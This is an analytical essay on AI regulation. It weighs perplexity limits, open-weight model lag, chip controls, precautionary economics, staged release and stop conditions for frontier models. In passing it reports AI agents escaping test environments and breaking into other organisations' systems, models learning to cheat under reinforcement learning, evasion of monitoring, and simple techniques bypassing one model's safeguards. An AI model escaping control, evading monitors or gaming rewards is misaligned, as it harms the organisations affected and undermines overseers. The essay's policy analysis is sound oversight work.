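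In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. No single company could meet these conditions, whereas a licence applicant has to satisfy an agency about one model.

The earlier rule for approving a model helps explain the appeal of a ban. If the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit, a regulator should refuse approval if the risk is above about 0.1 per cent, and nobody can show that the risk from a system this poorly understood is that low. But the line is hard to draw, because today's agents already have a good deal of all three properties and developers add to each in small steps. A ban that lasted until scientists agreed could also remain in force after the danger had passed,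 while patients waited for treatments that only a more capable system would find.

### OpenAI's rising limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a less absolute proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman agree with Aguirre that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

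Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. But Pachocki's proposal for a shared stopping point names no outside verifier, so it is still a voluntary promise, which competition weakens.

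### What perplexity measures

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next:

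loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability given to each correct fragment

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for a correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

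Pretraining loss is in one respect a more useful limit than training compute, because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model. It also doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. However, it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next fragment of text than even a small early language model. Someone would also have to decide which loss corresponds to which danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a fall of 0.05 in loss may mean a small improvement at one point on the scale and a huge one at another.

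The limit would also need frequent review. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.02 below the best current model's loss would take 11 months to bind at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one.

### Kaplan's objections

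Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most damaging weakness of a limit based on loss is that it misses capability gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit of 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

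Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones.

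The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained this way can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, so a year's improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it did not cover.

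Companies would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, and could apply them all at once if the limit rose or a company broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on those methods too, which would be far harder to police than a training run. They still support a perplexity limit, provided that a third party judges compliance, because delay allows more time for safety work and the companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. That seems the better basis for a limit, though each extra measure is another point on which the companies could disagree.

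### How far downloadable models trail

Even a perfect measure of capability would do little if companies outside the agreement soon caught up. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks how far open-weight models trail the leading ones, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a separate figure for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the latest results from Britain's AI Security Institute.

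| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
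| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's download |

Epoch AI's general figure is lower than its cyber figure, probably in part because developers can train their models for well-known public tests. The longer lag on private benchmarks fits this explanation. Hacking a network also requires a model to carry out many steps without losing track of the task, which general benchmarks mostly don't test. And closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in spring 2026, which developers of open models then had to match.

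Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, while AISI found that it matched models only four months older on narrow tasks. All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so the lag behind what companies use internally is longer.

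### What six months means for a licence

Suppose Heron, Northgate's imaginary model, is ready on 1 January and an equally capable open-weight model will appear on 1 July. A one-month review leaves Heron's customers five months instead of six to strengthen their defences before attackers can download the open-weight model. If the agency lets hospitals and software companies use Heron during the review, they still get all six months. Using the earlier figure of $100 billion in benefits over 15 months on sale, the delay costs about $6.7 billion. It is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by more than 0.13 percentage points.

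Refusal is harder to justify. If the danger is misuse, spread evenly over the 15 months, refusing Heron prevents only the first six months of it, or 40 per cent. The country still loses all of Heron's benefits if it also forbids the open model. The regulator should then refuse only if the risk exceeds 100 / (100 + 0.4 × 5,000), or about 4.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if no rival could catch up. If customers could lawfully switch to the open model in July, they would lose fewer benefits and the threshold would return to about 2 per cent. However, they might be using a less safe product.

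That worry is realistic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

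A six-month head start can still be valuable if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped trusted users find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open model arrived about five months later. Regulators should therefore usually prefer restricted access to outright refusal for cyber dangers. A head start is much less useful against engineered diseases, because nobody can vaccinate a population in six months against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

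### Extending a regime's reach

A large country can make approval a condition of selling in its market. The EU AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer models there, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would test foreign models before companies deployed them in the United States. Developers that want American or European customers have a strong reason to comply, but a criminal with a downloaded copy does not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open models. A law could at least require websites and cloud companies to stop hosting unlicensed models, but removing open models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

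Controls on chips apply before a foreign model exists. Chinese developers had got round American export rules by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Suppose the rule made a Chinese developer release a major model once a year instead of every six months. If each release still matched closed models from six months earlier, the developer's average lag would grow from nine months to twelve, because each model would go longer before being replaced. That would be a useful delay, but smuggling and more efficient training would shorten it. Chip controls also slow careful foreign developers as well as careless ones, and a government that regards the controls as an attack on its economy may be less willing to admit inspectors.

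Countries would need inspections to verify any limit. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could require hardware that reports or restricts its own use. Inspectors could also visit data centres. To complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With cooling, these might draw 40 megawatts, enough for a small town. If better methods cut the run to 10^25 operations, it would need only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and an inspector could easily overlook the building. Inspection therefore works best for the largest runs, and only while dangerous models still require runs of that size.

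### Declarations without obligations

No international agreement so far could support such inspections. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". A signatory can decide that testing is not appropriate, and the Call sets no deadline or common limit. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The incident alerts may be useful, since companies can start sharing them without a treaty.

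Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but he cannot oblige any country to join one. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, had already asked for an international body able to slow frontier development if necessary. Governments would have to grant such a body its powers by treaty, as states without nuclear weapons do when they accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without the United States and China, it would have authority over hardly any of the leading developers.

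### If rivals carry on

Opponents of limits conclude that if America stops, China will build the same systems a few months later, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the world will face the same danger with less American influence over it. President Trump had this in mind when he objected to a "blocker" on America's lead.

The argument is strongest for misuse of abilities that open models will soon have anyway, and much weaker for dangers that begin inside the leading companies. The models that broke out of test environments in 2026 and entered other organisations' systems belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an American law on internal deployment could have covered them without any foreign government's consent. New dangerous abilities also tend to appear first at the leading companies. Other developers learn from these companies' published methods and train on their models' output, so slowing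 the leading companies would probably slow the others somewhat.

How cautious a country can be on its own depends on the size of its lead and on how much development stops during a review. If Northgate keeps developing its next model while an agency examines Heron, a one-month review shortens a six-month lead to five months, and later reviews of the same length don't shorten it further. If all development stops for a month at each of three releases a year, the lead disappears in two years. If the country stops at a fixed capability limit, a rival that keeps up the same pace would catch up in six months and could then exceed the limit. A country that sets a limit alone has roughly that long to persuade its rivals to accept one.

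## What caution would require in practice

People can cite caution as a reason to delay a powerful model or to delay a law against it. Countries can cite it as a reason to slow their own developers or, if they fear falling behind, not to slow them. Caution is therefore a useful guide only with some rule for choosing which risks to accept while the evidence is incomplete.

### Weak and strong precaution

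At the 1992 Rio conference, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. This weak precautionary principle removes one excuse for doing nothing but still lets a government weigh the costs. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin called for precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that a strong principle like this is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

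Under the weak version, a regulator may require tests of Heron, Northgate's imaginary model, although nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Under the strong version, Heron stays off the market until Northgate proves it is safe.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Releasing Heron might help a criminal, but refusing it might lead to the deaths of patients whose hospitals would have used it. If every risky step is forbidden until someone proves it safe, the regulator may neither approve nor refuse Heron. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they fear losses more than they value gains, and because they look at one danger at a time.

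This objection defeats a universal rule, but it is much weaker against a law that specifies an activity and the dangers it covers. Such a law can put the burden of proof on developers without contradicting itself. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that the burden requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. That is an advantage when the developer knows the most about the product. Legislators still have to consider what the public loses when a developer cannot meet the burden.

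*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. Economists have worked out how much precaution each principle can justify.

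### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. They showed that when development is irreversible and better information will come later, leaving the land alone has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies if Northgate is deciding whether to publish Heron's parameters. Suppose publication would bring $10 billion of benefits in the first year. There is an 80 per cent chance that criminals find no serious use for Heron, in which case later years bring another $40 billion. Otherwise, publication does $100 billion of net harm in those later years.

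publish now: 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = $22 billion

wait a year, then publish only if it is safe: 0.8 × 40 = $32 billion

Waiting is better than publishing now because it gives up $10 billion but avoids an expected loss of $20 billion, which is the quasi-option value. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour publishing now, because it considers only the alternative of never publishing, which is worth nothing.

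Irreversibility does not always favour waiting. If the first-year benefits were $25 billion, publishing at once would be worth $37 billion and Northgate should go ahead. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original paper's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then balances against the costs as usual.

Waiting also has to yield new information. If Northgate knew no more after a year than before, waiting and then publishing would be worth only $12 billion. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve, and adds that waiting can be irreversible too. In its example of global warming, money spent on controls cannot be recovered, but neither can the time lost while the planet warms. A patient's death before a model finds a treatment is the same kind of irreversible loss.

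Whether waiting teaches us anything depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann contrast a forest, whose medicinal plants biologists can study without felling it, with an offshore oil field, where a company must drill to find out what is there. AI has risks of both kinds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether Heron writes attack code, but they will struggle to learn there how a thousand hospitals' purchasing agents will respond to one another.

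### Losses with no typical size

Expected-loss calculations work badly when enormous losses are only a little rarer than large ones.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a loss above $1 trillion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls a hundredfold each time the loss grows tenfold, then losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion add $18 billion to the expected loss, those between $10 trillion and $100 trillion add $1.8 billion, and larger losses add very little. But if the chance falls only tenfold each time, every such band adds $23 billion, and the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy or fat tail.

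Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that catastrophes tend to have fat tails because extreme events are too rare for anyone to be sure how likely the worst ones are, even after learning from every observation. In what Weitzman called the dismal theorem, the expected loss then has no finite limit, given certain assumptions about how much people dislike risk, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer.

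Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that the theorem holds only under special conditions that are often not met. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

The criticism is fair, since nobody can lose more than everything. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is $46 billion if the analyst counts losses up to $100 trillion and $69 billion if the limit is $1,000 trillion, so the estimate depends heavily on the limit chosen. An argument from infinite loss could also be used against caution. Winter and Bullock (2026) reply in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that AI's benefits might be just as large, because a powerful system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

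Even if the criticism is right, a regulator should not treat the most likely size of a disaster as its expected size. If nine disasters in ten would cost $1 trillion and the tenth would cost $100 trillion, the average cost is $10.9 trillion.

### How quickly to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year, and a sector already using the technology is unable to switch back with probability η. In simplified form, a sector should adopt when:

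extra output per year > μ × λ × η × present value of the loss from being stuck

In the illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent and η is 50 per cent. Their product is 0.5 per cent, so the extra output each year must exceed 0.5 per cent of the loss. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage should therefore adopt first, and adoption should usually speed up later.

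A technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption, because the damage it does grows along with its abilities. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The benefits also grow, but they continue for so long that a short delay loses only a small part of them.

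This holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth makes it best to adopt the technology faster. The 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about the size and timing of a disaster, so they are not a timetable.

The policy conclusions depend less on those guesses. Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and the most dangerous sectors may adopt it first. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector but could not change which sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the most harmful uses, while allowing free adoption elsewhere, can do better than no regulation.

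Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about it through use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in earnest.

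Suppose a new kind of agent brings $10 billion of benefits a year but has a 30 per cent chance of also doing $40 billion of damage a year, which can be discovered only through use. Its expected value in the first year is −$2 billion. But if a year of full use reveals whether the agent is harmful, and people can then withdraw it, the second year is worth 0.7 × 10, or $7 billion, so releasing the agent is worth $5 billion over the two years. If nobody can withdraw it, two years of use are worth −$4 billion and it should not be released.

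Between these cases, a partial release can be best. Suppose the chance of damage is 20 per cent, customers cannot stop using the agent once they start, and the chance of noticing any damage in the first year equals the share of customers who have the agent. Releasing it to two thirds of customers first, and to the rest only if no damage appears, is then worth about $4.7 billion, compared with $4 billion for releasing it to everyone at once.

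### A three-month delay

Suppose three months of testing would cost the public $6 billion in lost benefits and catch half of dangerous models, and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If C is the cost of the delay, q the share of the danger that testing removes and L the loss, testing pays when the chance of disaster p satisfies:

p > C / (q × L) = 6 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 1.2 per cent

| Situation | Cost of delay | Share of the danger removed | Loss | Delay pays if the chance of disaster is above |
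|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 billion | 50 per cent | $1 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| Larger disaster | $6 billion | 50 per cent | $10 trillion | 0.12 per cent |
| Weak test | $6 billion | 10 per cent | $1 trillion | 6 per cent |
| Test that teaches nothing | $6 billion | None | Any | Never |
| Rival releases first, customers stay loyal | $6 billion | 10 per cent | $1 trillion | 6 per cent |
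| Rival releases first, customers switch | $2 billion | 10 per cent | $1 trillion | 2 per cent |

In the two rows with a rival, criminals could do 80 per cent of the same harm with the rival's model, so testing Heron removes only a fifth as much danger as in the starting case. But if customers can switch to the rival's model, the public also loses less while it waits for Heron. Some dangers, such as Heron escaping Northgate's control, come only from Heron. The rival's release doesn't reduce how much testing can prevent these dangers, so if customers can switch, the threshold for them falls to 0.4 per cent.

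If the test also flags one safe model in ten, and each false alarm costs another $30 billion in delay and repairs, the threshold rises from 1.2 to about 1.8 per cent.

The formula also shows when to stop testing. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, which makes the first three months of testing worthwhile, and Heron passes. The chance that it is dangerous then falls to about 1 per cent. Even if a second round would catch half of the remaining danger, it would not be worth another $6 billion, so Northgate should release the model. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the second round would be worthwhile too.

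### Acting before the evidence is complete

In the delay formula, the loss stays fixed while people learn, but in a network of agents it may grow every day. Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from delay then multiplies, while the losses from acting early usually only add up. They would have regulators act on incomplete evidence in such cases. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for a full study of how likely the harm is.

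Suppose a fault in trading agents has done $1 million of damage, which will double every day if the fault is spreading. Restricting the agents for ten days would cost $50 million, at $5 million a day, but waiting ten days for a full report could let the damage reach about $1 billion. Restricting the agents at once is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the fault is spreading. If the fault adds only $1 million of damage a day, restrictions are never worthwhile, because they cost more than the damage they prevent. The case for early action therefore depends on how closely connected the agents are, which Kolt and colleagues treat as central.

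They also want rules that change as regulators learn, and they accept that supervising very many agents may require automated oversight, despite its faults. The laws and frameworks they compared allow for updates but do not specify what information would trigger one. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But open-ended discretion looks less attractive after a summer in which American developers could not find out what standard they had to meet. A regulator could publish triggers for known dangers and keep its discretion for unexpected ones.

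### Seven measures

The value of waiting comes from keeping a decision reversible while people learn more. Each measure in the table keeps decisions reversible, helps people learn, or does both, except for emergency powers, which are for use when the other measures have failed.

| Measure | Guards against | Who does it | Trigger | Main cost | Does it work without law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before a large step | Steps that nobody can take back | The developer writes it; an outside evaluator attacks it | A much larger training run, wider access for a model, release, or publication of parameters | Specialists' time and some delay | Partly |
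| Coverage of internal deployment | Theft, escape and sabotage before release | The developer keeps records; an evaluator or agency inspects them | A model gains access to the company's code, computers or training runs | Slower research; risk to trade secrets | Rarely |
| Staged release | Faults that tests miss | The developer | Each increase in users or permissions | Benefits lost while customers wait | Mostly |
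| Rollback plan | Dependence on a model that turns out to be unsafe | The developer and its customers | An essential service is about to rely on the model | Keeping an older system ready | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | The same failure happening elsewhere | Developers and users, to an agency | Harm or a near miss | Staff time; lawsuits and embarrassment | Partly |
| Stop conditions set in advance | Excuses made under commercial pressure | The developer proposes them; an agency approves changes | A measured result crosses a published limit | False alarms | Rarely |
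| Emergency powers that expire | Urgent danger that a developer will not stop | A named official, subject to a court | A written finding of imminent and severe harm | Lost benefits; possible abuse | No |

A safety case is most useful just before a step that removes an option. For Heron, Northgate might write one before training, another before the model starts writing the company's own code, and a third before release. Each can reuse much of the one before. Routine updates should not need a new safety case, or specialists will spend their time on paperwork instead of looking for dangers.

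The second of these safety cases matters because a model can do harm long before customers can use it. To cover internal deployment, developers would also have to record what the model does with its access, limit that access to what each task needs, and let an outside evaluator read the records. If these checks slow a research team by 5 per cent, a 40-week project would take about 42 weeks.

Staged release applies Gans's reasoning. Suppose Heron brings $100 billion of benefits over 15 months, as before, and might have a hidden fault that would cost $50 billion if every customer had it. Northgate releases Heron to 1 per cent of customers for a week, then to 10 per cent for another. The two weeks cost about $2.9 billion in lost benefits. If the fault always appeared in the first week, the stages would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault was above about 6 per cent. If each stage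 lasted a month, the chance would have to be above about 25 per cent, so the stages should last no longer than the fault takes to appear.

Some faults will not appear in a small release. If one failing agent would cause an average of 1.2 further failures when all customers use Heron, it might cause only 0.12 when a tenth do. The early stages would look calm, although a cascade could start once about 83 per cent of customers had the model. Northgate should therefore measure how often failures spread from agent to agent at each stage, as well as count them. Circuit breakers and agent identifiers would help contain any faults it missed.

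A rollback plan can make faster adoption safe, though it cannot recall parameters that have already been published. If the plan cuts the chance of being stuck with a harmful model from 50 to 10 per cent, the yearly gain needed to justify adoption under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule also falls by four fifths. But the plan works only if people practise it. A hospital that buys medicine through Heron could use its old system for one day every three months to check whether its staff still know the passwords.

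Incident reports are hard to make both fast and complete, so a developer could send a short automatic alert within an hour of a suspected cascade and a full account within days. Reports should include near misses, since other developers can learn as much from an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed as from one that succeeded. Employees who report dangers also need protection. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect workers who tell an agency about a substantial and specific danger, even when nobody has broken the law.

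Stop conditions need numerical thresholds, and setting them involves a compromise between missing dangerous models and stopping work on safer ones. Suppose Northgate agrees to stop work on Heron if the model escapes its test environment at least twice in 1,000 runs. A model that escapes once in 200 runs would trigger the rule about 96 per cent of the time. A model that escapes once in 2,000 runs would still trigger it about 9 per cent of the time. Northgate should also decide in advance what would let work resume, such as a repair and 3,000 further runs without an escape. Otherwise managers will negotiate the standard while the project is losing money.

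Emergency powers are the hardest measure to reconcile with caution. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to punish its enemies. That risk is real, but the American government lacked a suitable power in June 2026 and used export controls instead. A narrow power with the legal safeguards already described seems less dangerous than improvising again. An order under this power should last about as long as officials need to check the danger. If a laboratory can confirm a flaw in two weeks, a first order lasting three weeks is long enough.

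### What companies can do on their own

The chance of disaster that justifies a delay is different for a company than for the public. Three months without Heron would cost Northgate about $0.5 billion in profit, plus perhaps $3 billion if a rival took its customers. Northgate is worth $500 billion, so that is the most it can lose in a disaster. If testing halves the danger, Northgate gains from the delay when the chance of disaster without it is above 3.5 / (0.5 × 500), or 1.4 per cent.

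For a $1 trillion disaster, Northgate's threshold of 1.4 per cent is close to the public's 1.2 per cent, so a legal duty would change little. For a $10 trillion disaster, the public's threshold falls to 0.12 per cent while Northgate's stays at 1.4 per cent. Without the rival, Northgate's would be 0.2 per cent. A legal duty therefore matters most when the possible loss far exceeds the company's value and a competitor is close behind.

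Developers have good commercial reasons to offer staged release and rollback, because these measures mostly protect paying customers, who can sue or leave. Law is still useful where the customer provides an essential service to other people. A company may also write honest safety cases and share incident reports through an industry body, though it will be tempted to leave out whatever would help a plaintiff.

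Internal deployment is different because outsiders cannot see a breach, so neither customers nor rivals can punish one. Stop conditions fail because a developer that sets its own limit can also move it, as Anthropic did when it replaced its promise to pause. Northgate could make its limit harder to abandon by writing it into contracts with large customers, who could then sue. A law could achieve more by requiring that any looser limit apply only to the next model, not to the one about to cross the current limit.

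### Caution about regulation

A bad law can be as hard to withdraw as a bad model. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping but personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They make a similar criticism of the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it cannot be relied on to correct such mistakes quickly.

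Proponents of radical optionality would build the government's ability to act before deciding how it should act. Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need, test models, collect confidential reports and set up secure ways to share them. A reserve of specialists from private companies could advise in an emergency. Congress would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, and would not override state laws until it had a replacement. Where rules were necessary, many would be if-then rules, which apply only after a specified event.

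The argument resembles Arrow and Fisher's, but applies to passing a law rather than developing land. Waiting to regulate keeps options open if the government learns in the meantime, which the programme is designed to ensure. Waiting without preparation would be a mistake, because recruiting experts and building secure laboratories takes years.

This preparation is cheap compared with the losses at stake. A three-year, $300 million programme would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.03 percentage points. Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount. That is too much because specialists are scarce, and an agency that hired them all would leave none to work on safety inside companies or to evaluate models independently.

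A more serious difficulty is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate once the need becomes clear. Kolt and colleagues warn that by then it may be too late to act effectively. Flexible rules are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a proposed rule requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the government abandoned the proposal.

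If-then rules can deal with both problems if legislators pass them early. Congress could pass a law requiring licensing for one class of models once two independent evaluators report that a model has crossed a published danger threshold. Companies would know the rule before they trained the model. The licensing regime could expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so a mistaken regime would end without a vote to repeal it.
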